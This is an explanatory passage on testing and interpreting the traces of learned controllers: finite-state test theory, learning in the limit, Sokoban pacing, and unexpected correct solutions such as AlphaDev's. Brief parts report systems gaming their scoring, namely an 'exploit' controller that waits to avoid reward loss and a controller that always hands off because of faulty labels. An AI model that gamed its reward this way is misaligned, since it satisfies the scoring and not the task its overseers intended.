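An electronics lesson from MIT OpenCourseWare asks students to work out the state diagram of a light with two buttons. A student who presses the buttons in various orders for an hour finds that button 0 always turns the light off and button 1 always turns it on. A machine with two states would do this, but so would one that behaves the same way for a million presses and then leaves the light off for good.

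The mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that this problem is general. Whatever experiments are performed on a finite-state machine, another machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. Moore also showed that, given a limit on the number of states, a finite experiment can identify the machine's behaviour, provided that the machine can get from any of its states to any other and no two of its states behave alike.

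Strings of one repeated letter show why a limit on the number of states helps. Suppose a controller with at most *m* states reads only A's on its way out. Within *m* steps it must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. A run of *m* A's therefore shows every action the controller would take on a longer run of A's. The counting automaton has twelve states, so twelve A's are certain to reveal its early turn.

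Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, turned this idea into a practical method for comparing two machines. Let the known machine have *n* states and the other machine at most *m*. The tester needs two collections of input sequences:

- *P* contains sequences that reach every state of the known machine, and then use every possible transition out of it.
- *W* contains sequences that tell the known machine's states apart, because any two states respond differently to at least one of them.

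The test set contains every combination of a sequence from *P*, up to *m* − *n* arbitrary symbols, and a sequence from *W*, in that order. Chow proved that if both machines accept the same symbols, have no redundant states, and agree on all of these tests, then they agree on every input.

The sequences in *W* are necessary because an action can be right while the next state is wrong, which Chow calls a transfer error. A tester who uses every transition once will see any wrong output, but can miss a transfer error if the test ends before the wrong state affects an output. In a trace of addition, for instance, a controller may write the right digit but fail to keep the carry, and the inspector has to read the next column to see the mistake.

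Chow applied the method by hand to three software designs, assuming each time that the correct version had no more states than the design. Each design needed few enough sequences for a patient inspector to check. A process-control module with five states needed 48 sequences averaging three symbols each, which revealed an error that a tester could have missed even after testing every pair of consecutive transitions. A graphics language needed about 400 sequences, which revealed eight errors. A telephone-switching design needed 135, but Chow had checked only a few and found no errors.

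For a learned system, the two-state Reverse automaton can serve as the known machine and the controller as the other one. This requires treating all letters as the same symbol and adding a rule for what the automaton does if it meets r on the way back. Three short sequences are enough if the controller also has at most two states, but the method requires 3,072 if it may have twelve, because there are 1,024 possible strings of ten extra symbols.

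A neural controller may have far more than twelve states. One that stores 200 numbers of 32 bits each could in principle have 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ states, so a test based on that limit would be impossible to run. A feed-forward controller that remembers only its last action has very few states, so a small number of traces can support a much broader conclusion. The method would also reject some correct controllers, because it requires their actions to match the intended ones. In Zaremba and colleagues' addition task, for example, controllers found three correct ways of moving across the grid.

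### What observed actions add in theory

Chow's tester can give the machine any sequence of symbols. An inspector of a tape-moving controller has less freedom, because the controller's movements determine what it reads next. A related problem in learning theory is to identify a rule from observed examples.

The computer scientist E. Mark Gold introduced the standard framework for learning rules from examples in 1967. The learner sees inputs one at a time, each with its correct output, and proposes a rule after each. Every possible input eventually appears. The learner succeeds if, after some finite number of examples, it proposes a correct rule and keeps it from then on, even if it can't tell that it has reached that point.

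Gold proved that no algorithm can succeed for every computable function, meaning every function that some program computes for all inputs. An opponent can defeat any learner by choosing the function's outputs as the learner watches. The opponent shows 0s until the learner's rule predicts that the next output will be 0, then shows a 1 and goes back to 0s. A function that is 0 from some point on is computable, so a successful learner must eventually predict 0 again, and the opponent can then show another 1. The opponent follows a definite procedure, so the resulting function is also computable, but the learner names a wrong rule infinitely many times.

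Watching the actions removes this obstacle. *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* (Papazov and Flammarion, 2025) proves this for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a controller with a finite number of states and an unlimited tape. The learner is given the machine's action traces but not its internal states. It lists all finite controllers in order of size and always chooses the first one that fits every trace so far. Only finitely many wrong controllers come before the first right one, and each eventually conflicts with some trace, so the learner ends up with a right one.

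Gold's learner can't use this strategy because it can't always rule out a wrong program. A program that is still running may be about to give the right answer, or it may never stop. With a trace, the learner can rule out a wrong program by comparing the actions one at a time. Papazov and Flammarion also show that the learner can manage with much less information than a trace. A rough upper limit on how long each computation took is enough on its own, because it lets the learner discard programs that run for too long.

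They also prove that inputs and outputs alone are enough if the learner knows in advance a suitable limit on how running time grows with input size. This covers all functions computable in polynomial time, including reversal, addition and multiplication. Gold's theorem therefore doesn't prevent an inspector from identifying the algorithm in the Reverse study. The obstacle is that all these guarantees concern what happens eventually, and an inspector has to stop after a limited number of traces.

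Papazov and Flammarion ask how much data is enough to identify a machine's function if a helpful teacher chooses the examples. They prove that no computable formula can limit that amount based on the machine's description, even for machines that always finish in time proportional to the length of the input.

The proof uses two machines, a "yes" machine and a "no" machine, built from an arbitrary program. Each simulates the program for as many steps as its own input has symbols. If the program stops within that time, the yes machine outputs 1 and the no machine outputs 0. Otherwise, both halt with identical traces. The two machines therefore behave identically on every input too short for the program to finish. If a formula gave a length by which any difference must have appeared, someone could run both machines on all inputs up to that length and find out whether the program ever stops. Alan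 Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

The counting automaton is a mild example of the same problem, since its trace also matches the correct one until the input reaches a certain length. But the yes and no machines need a tape they can write on and reread to run their simulation. The controllers in Zaremba and colleagues' experiments could not write on the input tape and had no memory tape, so they could not run such a simulation. The RL-NTM has rewritable storage in its memory tape, and a language-model agent has it in the files it edits. For these systems, the number of controller states alone does not determine how long the test inputs must be.

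The result bounds the total length of the examples but not the number an inspector needs. One long enough input distinguishes the yes machine from the no machine. Papazov and Flammarion leave open whether a few well-chosen examples could always be enough for an efficient learner.

### Choosing the inputs

More traces of the same kind may reveal nothing, so an inspector should first decide which wrong procedures are plausible and find inputs on which they would behave differently. For Reverse, the obvious candidate is a learned turning point. The inspector should try strings just beyond the longest training length and then increase the length in large steps, because the multiplication controllers that did well at 100 digits failed at 1,000. Strings in which neighbouring letters differ also help. A string of repeated A's can expose a miscount, but its output doesn't show which cell each A came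 from. A palindrome such as LEVEL is a poor choice for checking outputs because a controller that copied it would get the right answer.

Every situation the intended algorithm covers should occur at least once in the traces, and the run should continue long enough afterwards to expose a transfer error. For an addition algorithm, this means including every pair of digits with and without an incoming carry. Such coverage supports a firm conclusion only if the controller has few states, but it takes little effort and reveals simple mistakes quickly.

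Inputs with extreme or regular patterns are worth testing separately because random sampling almost never produces them. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small controllers on action traces of arithmetic, in one case using only 25 traces of binary additions with numbers of at most three digits. Some of the controllers could then add numbers of 5,000 digits. At each length, the basic test required every action to match the reference on ten random pairs. Because of the Neural GPU's failures, they added a stricter test that also used all pairs of numbers made from a single repeated digit, such as 777 and 444.

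By the sampling formula, ten clean random pairs rule out only flaws that affect more than about 26 per cent of inputs of that length. The repeated-digit pairs improve on this, but they miss the hardest carries in addition, which pass through a column that would not otherwise have produced one, as in 9999 + 0001. Every column produces its own carry in 7777 + 4444, for example, and no column produces one in 4444 + 5555. This gap matters less for a controller that handles one column at a time than for the Neural GPU. In addition to the tests, Papazov and colleagues extract simple automata from the trained controllers and prove them correct.

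When a computer can check the outputs, it should run as many cases as possible before anyone reads a trace. The inspector can then concentrate on the failures and on correct answers that may have come from an unsound procedure. Some traces should still come from random inputs, since an inspector will not think of every flaw. An inspector with time to read 100 traces of a Reverse controller might use 30 for long and unusual strings and choose the other 70 at random from strings of the lengths the controller will process in use. If those 70 contain no fault, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that any flaw visible in a trace affects less than about 4.2 per cent of such strings.

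## Actions that look useless, and what they show

After following the seven steps for reading a trace, an inspector has a list of unexplained actions. Many will be apparently useless, meaning that the inspector can't see how they contribute to the result. Such actions sometimes show that a system has failed to learn its task, but they can also be part of a correct solution.

### The memory head that wandered

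The RL-NTM's failure on RepeatCopy is a simple example. In this task, the controller reads a number and a string and must write the string that many times. In the failed run that Zaremba and Sutskever print, the input is 2LKDLTP7KL, so the correct output is LKDLTP7KL twice. The input head could only move forward. Zaremba and Sutskever explain that the controller should have copied the string to the memory tape and worked from the copy, but the memory head moved at random. They call this "clearly incorrect" and add that training could not recover from it. A plausible reason is that the controller gets no reward for storing symbols or moving the memory head in an orderly way until it does both, because it needs both to retrieve the string.

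The inference from the wandering head to a wrong solution has four premises:

1. The input head cannot go back, so the system must store symbols in order to write them again.
2. The memory tape is the only place to store them.
3. A system that stores symbols on the tape moves the memory head in an orderly way.
4. The memory head did not move in an orderly way.

The system does need to store part of the string, but not all of it. It has to write the ninth symbol before it starts the second copy, and it can't read that symbol until the symbol comes into view. The head's view covers five cells, so by then at least the first four symbols are out of view. The system therefore has to store at least four symbols of this string, and at least five of the longest training strings, which had ten.

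The weakest premise is that only the tape can hold these symbols. As in ForwardReverse, the controller might be able to hold a short string internally. Four symbols take about 20 bits, and the controller has 35 memory cells. It could therefore succeed on every string the inspector tests without using the tape, even though a general solution needs the tape.

A system could also store symbols on the tape in an order a reader wouldn't recognise. The controller receives a list of its previous actions, so it could track the head's position, scatter the symbols over the tape and return to each one later. An inspector should therefore check whether the head retraces its earlier path while the controller writes, even if that path looks jumbled.

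It is hard to judge from one run whether a movement is random. The first version of Zaremba and Sutskever's paper only describes the movement, while a later version also prints the head's path. The RL-NTM samples its moves, so an inspector could run it several times on the same string and compare the paths. If the paths have nothing in common but the outputs are all correct, the output probably doesn't depend on where the head goes.

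The system never solved the task, so Zaremba and Sutskever knew without the trace that it had failed. The trace helped them locate the fault in its use of memory. An inspector who saw only the head wandering would find it harder to tell whether the system had failed.

### Comparing three hypotheses

Suppose that the valid inputs are strings of up to ten symbols, and that an inspector sees the memory head wander but doesn't yet know whether the outputs are right. The controller may have learned the intended algorithm, an unexpected correct solution such as storing the symbols internally, or a wrong solution. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis after the observation. The inspector multiplies the hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of a wandering head if that hypothesis is true, then divides by the sum of the three products. The numbers here are purely illustrative:

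| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Chance of a wandering head | Product | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended algorithm | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 2% |
| Unexpected correct solution | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.030 | 11% |
| Wrong solution | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.240 | 87% |

The observation nearly rules out the intended algorithm, which goes from slightly more likely than a wrong solution to 48 times less likely. It does much less to separate a wrong solution from an unexpected correct one. A wrong solution was already four times as likely as an unexpected correct one, and the observation doubles that ratio to eight, so most of the difference between them comes from the priors.

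The prior for an unexpected correct solution is also the hardest to choose. An inspector who ignores this possibility will put the chance of a wrong solution at 98 per cent. With priors of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the chance is only 56 per cent. Game-playing and sorting programs have made sound moves that looked like mistakes, so a prior near zero is hard to defend.

Reading more traces may not help, because a controller that ignores the tape will probably let the head wander in every run, whether it stores the symbols internally or fails to store them. Ten runs with a wandering head then provide little more evidence than one. An inspector who treated them as independent evidence would mistakenly conclude that a wrong solution was about 4,000 times as likely as an unexpected correct one.

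The output is much more informative than the trace. Suppose a wrong solution repeats a given string correctly only 5 per cent of the time, while a correct solution always does. After one correct output, the probability of a wrong solution falls from 87 to about 26 per cent, and the probability of an unexpected correct solution rises to 64 per cent. An incorrect output rules out both the intended solution and an unexpected correct one, however orderly the trace looks.

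### How costs change the evidence

Apparently useless actions have at least five possible explanations, and what they indicate depends partly on whether training penalised them.

| Explanation | Example | Effect of a penalty on every step |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom of failure | The memory head wanders because the controller never learned to use the tape | Training should discourage the action, but a system stuck with a bad strategy may keep it |
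| Harmless leftover | The memory head drifts during a task that doesn't need the memory | The action should become rare, because it costs reward and earns none |
| Information gathering | The controller moves along a string without writing, to find the end marker | The action should survive only if the information is worth the steps |
| Buying time to compute | A network moves back and forth while it works out a plan | The action should survive only if the extra computation is worth the steps |
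| Artefact of the scoring | A controller keeps waiting because every symbol it writes can only lower its reward | The penalty may remove the artefact or replace it with another |

Reinforcement learning tends to make an action more common if taking it, rather than skipping it, raises later rewards on average by more than the action's immediate penalty, and less common if the gain is smaller than the penalty. If the action has no penalty and no average effect on later rewards, training has no systematic effect on it, so a habit from the controller's random starting point can persist.

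The RL-NTM's reward depends only on the symbols it writes, so moving the memory head does not reduce the reward. This is one reason the example gives an unexpected correct solution a 0.3 chance of a wandering head. If every head movement had reduced the reward, a well-trained controller that stored the symbols internally would probably have kept the memory head still. Lowering 0.3 to 0.03 would reduce the posterior probability of an unexpected correct solution from 11 to about 1 per cent. However, a controller with a wrong solution would also have had a reason to keep the head still, so the inspector would need to reconsider the 0.6 for a wrong solution as well.

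A limit on the number of steps can indirectly penalize useless actions. In ForwardReverse, a 15-symbol string needs nearly all the steps allowed, so a wasted movement of the input head could leave too few steps to finish. This may be why the run became less jittery with longer training.

A penalty on an action is informative only if it applied during training. A step limit that applies only in a test can make an action harmful, but the system had no chance to unlearn that action. Useless actions can also survive a training penalty if training ends too early, or if the system can't distinguish the cases where the action helps from those where it doesn't. When a well-trained system often takes an action that was penalized in training, the inspector should look for a hidden benefit before calling the action a failure.

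### The Sokoban network that paces

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found such a benefit in an action that looks like a waste of time. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers trained a recurrent network using the design from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). Because the network is recurrent, it can continue a calculation while the player moves.

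The network sometimes "paces", walking the player in a cycle without touching a box, which leaves the puzzle exactly as it was. The network can only move up, down, left or right, so it cannot simply wait.

The reward scheme penalises pacing. The network receives −0.1 for every step, +1 for each box it pushes onto a target, −1 for each box it pushes off one, and +10 for completing the level. Training also discounts rewards by 3 per cent for each step of delay. Six steps of pacing therefore incur about 0.6 in penalties and reduce the value of later rewards by about 17 per cent. After two billion steps of training, a habit with no benefit should have become rare.

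Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 cycles on medium-difficulty levels, after merging those that overlapped. Most began in the first five steps of a level. The researchers suspected that the network cycled to gain time to plan before an irreversible push. On levels that the network could solve only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

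To test this explanation, they gave the network time without making it walk, by showing it the same position repeatedly and discarding the moves it chose. Six of these forced no-ops at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. In one level, the network had walked back and forth several times before touching a box. After six no-ops, it went straight to the first box and then played the same solution as before.

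The loss of the early cycles after six no-ops doesn't by itself prove that the cycles were useful, because a habit triggered by the network's blank initial state might also wear off in that time. But the no-ops increased the share of levels solved by 4.7 per cent, which suggests that the network used the time. Taufeeque and colleagues also estimated the network's plan from its internal state and found that the plan improved about 60 per cent faster during cycles than at comparable moments outside them.

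To test individual cycles, the researchers waited until the network was about to begin a cycle of *N* steps and gave it *N* no-ops instead. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then followed the same path as in the original run for at least 30 steps. The median solution to the ordinary training levels is 30 steps long, so a match of this length can cover a whole solution. Where the paths matched, the network evidently needed the time but not the moves. The remaining levels are harder to interpret, because a different path may be just as good as the original one.

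The researchers also retrained the network with a no-op among its available actions. Each move still carried a penalty of 0.1, while the penalty for a no-op was between 0.05 and 0.1. As the no-op penalty shrank, the networks waited more often, but the total number of steps spent waiting or pacing stayed roughly constant. Waiting should not have replaced the cycles if they were accidental. However, the success rate fell from about 70 to 60 per cent, so the retrained networks were not otherwise identical to the original.

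For comparison, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet, a network that keeps no internal state between steps. As *An investigation of model-free planning* notes, such a network can't carry planning over from one step to the next. If the player walks in a circle and returns to the same position, the ResNet repeats its earlier calculation, so pacing doesn't help it plan further. It also solved fewer of the medium levels, about 59 per cent against 77 per cent for the recurrent network. This doesn't isolate the effect of pacing, because the networks differ in other ways, including that the ResNet has more than twice as many parameters.

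Taufeeque and colleagues caution that some cycles may be accidental, because the estimated plan improved no faster during them than elsewhere. They also found little evidence that the network generates several complete plans and compares them, so it may use "time to plan" to gradually improve one plan. Extra time can also do harm. The network solved one level with up to 16 no-ops but failed it with 32 or more. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later examined the network's planning mechanism, which a list of moves cannot show.

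The network also walks in cycles when it has made a level unsolvable, and continues until time runs out. An inspector who sees a cycle therefore has to check whether the level is still solvable before deciding what the cycle indicates. Taufeeque and colleagues excluded cycles after the last box placement from the retraining results, because the count would otherwise have depended mainly on the time limit.

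### A key that opens nothing

A language model's useless action may come from training on other tasks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to move through a grid to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid. In one version, it had to collect a key to get through a locked door, and it succeeded in all 100 runs.

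The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached the goal in almost 99 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent. About 97 per cent of its moves were on a shortest route to the goal, and 75 per cent of the remaining moves went towards the key. This suggests that the key attracted the model, although random wrong moves would also sometimes go towards the key, at a rate that depends on the layout.

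Another grid had two equally short routes, with a key on one of them. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, whereas a model with no preference between the routes would have done so about half the time. Collecting the key required no extra steps, but the model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs when the key was present, against 75.5 per cent on the same grids without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, the difference is four runs and could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that the key reduced success is weaker than the evidence that it affected the route.

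Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes influenced its actions even when the task gave no reason to collect a key. The detour would then be a leftover from earlier training. The model had not been trained with reinforcement learning on these grids, so the penalty argument that applies to the Sokoban network doesn't apply to it.

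The model probably understood the task, since it used the key successfully every time the door was locked and usually reached the goal when no key was needed. An inspector who saw only the 17 per cent of runs with a pickup might conclude that it didn't understand.

### A controller that always hands off

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) describe a useless-looking action that came from the scoring. They trained a controller to choose what kind of action a language-model agent should take next, such as looking something up, asking the user or making a change. On τ²-bench, a customer-service test related to τ-Bench, it could also hand the case to a human. The controller chose to hand off at all 6,771 decisions, 5,681 in retail tasks and 1,090 in airline tasks.

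The obvious conclusion is that the controller had learned nothing. Liu and colleagues traced the pattern to the way they had made its training labels:

1. They copied an unfinished episode and forced the agent to take one of the available actions.
2. They let the agent continue for a fixed number of turns, then cut the episode off.
3. They asked the test's own grader to score the result.

The grader gave zero to any episode that didn't end with the agent or the user stopping, so cutting an episode off gave it zero, however well the agent was doing. Handing off was the only action that could score above zero, because it ended the episode by itself. A controller that learned the labels well would therefore always hand off.

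The 6,771 decisions provide little more information than a few dozen would, because they all reflect the same fault in the labels. They don't show whether the controller could choose sensibly with valid labels. A table of the average label for each action would have made the fault obvious, but reading more traces wouldn't have revealed it.

Liu and colleagues considered two repairs. They could let every copied episode run to its natural end, which takes more computing time, or check the agent's partial results directly and give partial credit. They refused to mark the shortened episodes as if the agent had chosen to stop, because it had made no such choice.

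### Replacing or deleting the action

An inspector who can stop and restart a system can test an explanation directly. The inspector saves the system just before the suspicious action, makes one change, lets it continue and compares the result with an unchanged run. The right change depends on the explanation:

| Suspected explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
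| Harmless leftover | Delete the action | The result stays the same |
| Buying time to compute | Replace the action with the same number of no-ops, then try deleting it without replacement | The no-ops preserve the result, but deletion makes it worse |
| Information gathering | Allow the action but hide what it reveals | Later choices get worse |
| Artefact of the scoring | Correct the scoring and train the system again | The action becomes rare |

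Actions are simplest to delete when they leave the environment unchanged. For example, an inspector can delete a closed cycle in Sokoban, and the player will still start the next action from the same square. If the inspector deletes one step from the middle of a route, the network has to continue from a different square, so its later moves may change even if the deleted step had no special purpose. It can be easier to change the environment instead, as Arghal and colleagues did when they removed the useless key and kept the rest of the grid.

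The comparison also needs a measure of how much results vary between repeated runs. Liu and colleagues' labelling method is itself a substitution test, since it tries each available action from the same saved state. On ToolSandbox, a test of tool use, they repeated the labelling three times with different random seeds. The best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points, even though they had set the language model to output its most probable words. When they ran the unmodified agent twice on complete tasks, its average score changed by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single substitution can therefore mislead even when an average over many is fairly stable.

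Finding no difference doesn't prove that the action is useless. The system may recover from the change later in the run, as Liu and colleagues point out about their own labels. The action may also matter only in rare cases that a small sample of runs misses. A faulty grader can also distort the comparison. With the shortened episodes on τ²-bench, replacing a hand-off with any other action would always have scored zero.

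An inspector could test the wandering memory head by taking a controller that repeats short strings correctly and blanking its memory tape before every step. If the outputs stay correct, the controller isn't using the tape, and the inspector should try longer strings to see whether the controller's internal storage runs out. If the outputs become wrong, the controller may have been using the tape in a way the inspector didn't recognise, or it may have reacted badly to a blank tape that it never encountered in training. The inspector should then try a milder change, such as blanking only the cells that the controller never revisits.

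If the outputs are wrong from the start, as they were in Zaremba and Sutskever's experiment, the inspector can force the memory head to follow the reference trace. Correct outputs would then show that the controller had learned what to store and retrieve but not where to move the head. If the outputs were still wrong, the head's wandering would be at most part of the problem.

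## Correct solutions the inspector did not expect

An inspector with a reference trace can often tell within a few steps that a controller is departing from it, but telling whether the controller is wrong takes more work.

A correct solution gives the right result on every valid input, by whatever method. It is also unexpected if its method is neither one of the procedures the inspector had in mind nor a minor variant of one. Whether a solution is unexpected therefore depends on what the inspector knows, while its correctness does not. Three other kinds of solution are easy to confuse with it:

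| Kind of solution | Right on every valid input? | How it relates to the intended algorithm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected correct solution | Yes | Uses a different method | A sorting controller that follows no sorting method the inspector knows |
| Variant of the intended algorithm | Yes | Uses the same method with some details changed | Mergesort that starts from stacks of four papers instead of one |
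| Lucky heuristic | No | Agrees on the inputs tested, but relies on something that isn't true of all inputs | A Reverse controller that turns back after ten letters |
| Exploit | No, though it scores well | Satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task | A controller that waits forever because it loses reward only when it writes |

The line between a variant and a different method is unclear, as Blass and his co-authors argued, but confusing the two does little harm because both are correct. Mistaking an exploit for a clever solution, or the reverse, is more serious. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues contrast creative solutions that no human would have recommended with degenerate ones, such as exploiting a bug in a simulator. They argue that an agent has to understand its user's intentions to tell the two apart.

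### Several ways to add

Zaremba and colleagues examined the controllers they had trained to add and found three correct solutions, each moving the head over the input differently. The two numbers are on a grid, one above the other, and the head starts on the last digit of the top number. It reads one digit at a time and can move up, down, left or right. The controller can also wait before writing.

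The table shows four of the many possible ways to add 478 and 256. The examples are constructed for illustration, and in each one the controller writes the answer, 734, from right to left. Each entry gives the digit the head reads and what the controller does next.

| Step | Zigzag | Back to the top | Loop | Row by row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, down | 8, down | 8, down | 8, left |
| 2 | 6, write 4, left | 6, write 4, up | 6, write 4, left | 7, left |
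| 3 | 5, up | 8, left | 5, up | 4, down |
| 4 | 7, write 3, left | 7, down | 7, down | 2, right |
| 5 | 4, down | 5, write 3, up | 5, write 3, left | 5, right |
| 6 | 2, write 7 | 7, left | 2, up | 6, write 4, left |
| 7 | | 4, down | 4, down | 5, write 3, left |
| 8 | | 2, write 7 | 2, write 7 | 2, write 7 |

An inspector whose only reference is the zigzag would reject the other three routes. "Back to the top" departs from it at step 2, the loop at step 4, and "row by row" at step 1. If the reference were "back to the top", the inspector would reject the zigzag. Two of the routes contain steps that look useless, such as reading the 8 a second time, but these steps move the head to where it needs to be next.

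The first three routes work for numbers of any length. The controller only has to remember one digit and a carry, and it always sees both digits of a column before it writes the sum. "Row by row" also gives 734, but the controller has to remember the whole top number until the head comes back along the bottom row. As in ForwardReverse, the amount to store grows with the input, so a controller with a fixed number of states must fail once the numbers are long enough. The inspector can discover this by working out how much each route has to store, but not from the mismatch with the zigzag, because two correct routes don't match it either.

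Zaremba and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for each correct digit and did not penalize movement, which may be why training did not converge on one route. They measured the difficulty of addition by the length of one solution, which takes two steps per column, and noted that this measure was approximate because other solutions exist.

With all the training improvements, ten out of ten runs learned to add 100-digit numbers and also succeeded at 1,000 digits. On the harder tasks, accuracy began to fall at thousands of digits. Zaremba and colleagues attribute the drop to the network's inability to represent an automaton perfectly. The route over the grid can therefore be correct for every length even though the network following it eventually makes mistakes.

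### Controllers that overtook their teacher

A controller trained only to copy a teacher's traces can at best equal the teacher. Yujia Li, Felix Gimeno, Pushmeet Kohli and Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind wanted controllers that did better, so in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs* they combined a small reward for imitation with reinforcement learning that penalized every step. The controller had no internal memory. Its inputs were how a few items compared, which function it was in and its previous action.

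The paper's best sorting controller was trained on lists of 30 to 50 items, with a hand-coded quicksort as its teacher. Quicksort chooses one item, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, then repeats this on each side. On lists of 10,000 items, the controller took 338,948 steps on average and quicksort took 368,339. On lists of 100,000 items, they took about 4.23 million and 4.60 million. The controller used about 8 per cent fewer steps at both lengths and sorted every list in the tests. It was not faster in practice, because running a neural network at each step takes much longer than executing an ordinary instruction.

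Videos of the runs show the controller behaving differently from quicksort, which rules out one way of proving it correct. Li and colleagues could in principle verify a controller that only imitates its teacher by listing every observation it might receive and checking that it always chooses the teacher's action. If the teacher is correct, the controller must be too. The list is finite, even though inputs can be any length, because the controller sees only the results of comparisons. For a simpler sorting interface, they estimate about 35 billion possible observations. A controller that has surpassed its teacher no longer chooses the same actions, so this method doesn't apply. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not yet prove such controllers correct, and left the problem for future work.

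The environment also made the task easier than sorting usually is, by counting the neighbouring pairs in the right order and ending the run when the list was sorted. The controller never had to recognise that it had finished, so it could fail only by running out of steps. There was still no proof that it would always reach a sorted list.

An inspector can sometimes check a single run without any teacher. *AlgoPilot* (2025) describes a controller that sorts by comparing two items and swapping them if necessary, and prints a trace for a list of six. Call the items A to F in their original order, in positions 0 to 5:

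| Comparison | Positions | Result | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 4 | A > E, swap | E B C D A F |
| 2 | 2 and 3 | C > D, swap | E B D C A F |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | A > F, swap | E B D C F A |
| 4 | 1 and 2 | B > D, swap | E D B C F A |
| 5 | 3 and 4 | C > F, swap | E D B F C A |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | B < F | E D B F C A |
| 7 | 0 and 1 | E < D | E D B F C A |
| 8 | 3 and 4 | F < C | E D B F C A |
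| 9 | 4 and 5 | C > A, swap | E D B F A C |

Bubble sort compares only neighbours, so this trace departs from it at the first action. Comparison 8 is also redundant, because comparison 5 had already shown that C is larger than F. Yet the trace shows that the final list is in order. Comparisons 7, 4, 6, 3 and 9 show, respectively, that E < D, D < B, B < F, F < A and A < C. This proves that the run was correct, although it doesn't prove that the controller would sort every other list.

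Li and colleagues also trained controllers to find an item in a list that is already sorted. The standard method is binary search, which looks at the middle item, discards the half that can't contain the target, and repeats. The controller trained with binary search as its teacher found the right answer in every test, but its advantage did not last:

| Items in the list | Binary search, average steps | Learned controller, average steps |
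|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 14.6 | 18.4 |
| 500 | 19.1 | 41.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 85.8 |

Near the training range, the number of steps the controller took grew much as it does for binary search, but far outside that range it grew in proportion to the length of the list. Between 500 and 1,000 items, the controller's steps roughly doubled, while binary search needed fewer than three more. Li and colleagues describe this as a degree of specialisation. The controller's method was better than its teacher's for short lists and much worse for long ones.

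The controller found the item in every test, but its solution is incorrect if the specification also requires search time proportional to the logarithm of the list's length. An inspector who judged the controller on lists of 20 to 50 items would have seen only the improvement.

### A move that looked like a mistake

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game is now the usual example of a good but unexpected solution from a machine.

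The commentators first thought something had gone wrong. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, whose author was watching live, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank who was explaining the game in English, took the move for a transmission error. A participant in the online discussion *what was so great about move 37* recalls that Redmond put the stone on the demonstration board and then moved it elsewhere. The move resembled a familiar one called a shoulder hit, but it was further from the edge than players normally play one. Redmond's co-commentator said he had thought it was a mistake.

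AlphaGo won the game and took the match 4–1. Google, DeepMind's owner, estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played move 37. This figure measures how unusual the move was, not how good. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game had the same estimated probability, and Google says it won him that game.

Winning the game doesn't prove that the move was good either, because a player can win despite a poor move. Leike and colleagues write that move 37 "completely turned the game in AlphaGo's favor". The main developer of KataGo, a later Go program, disagrees in *what was so great about move 37*. Modern programs, which are stronger than AlphaGo was, give evaluations of the position that change little over that move and the next few. They rate the move as good, but they rate other moves AlphaGo had about as highly, and Lee's reply as fine. KataGo's network gives the move a probability of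 about 25 per cent before any search, so the move is no longer unusual for a strong program.

Move 37 is a good example of a false rejection but a weaker example of a brilliant discovery. The rules of Go specify who has won a finished game, but nobody can calculate whether a move in the middle of a full-sized game is correct. The commentators compared Move 37 with patterns that experts had found reliable. Those patterns were a reasonable guide to what a professional would do, but the commentators mistakenly treated them as a test of which moves could work.

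### The instruction AlphaDev removed

Sorting programs have a complete specification, so disputes about them are easier to settle. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained a system called AlphaDev to write very short sorting programs. At each step it added one processor instruction, such as copying a number or comparing two. It earned rewards for sorting test lists correctly and for keeping the program short or fast.

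AlphaDev sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. The benchmark was a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that put the smaller of two numbers first. Call the three numbers A, B and C. The network first compares B with C and swaps them if necessary, so that B ≤ C from then on. It then compares A with C, and finally the smaller of those two with B. The last two comparisons produce these outputs:

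| Position | Sorting network | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|
| First | min(A, B, C) | min(A, B) |
| Second | max(min(A, C), B) | max(min(A, C), B) |
| Third | max(A, C) | max(A, C) |

AlphaDev's version of the first line ignores C and saves an instruction. This works because an earlier comparison has already put B and C in order, so C can never be smaller than both A and B. Without that comparison, A = 2, B = 3 and C = 1 would produce 2, 3, 2, losing the 1 and repeating the 2. The comparison swaps B and C, so the result is 1, 2, 3. An inspector who compared only this part of the program with the textbook version would mistake the shortcut for an error, because it is correct only given what the earlier instructions guarantee.

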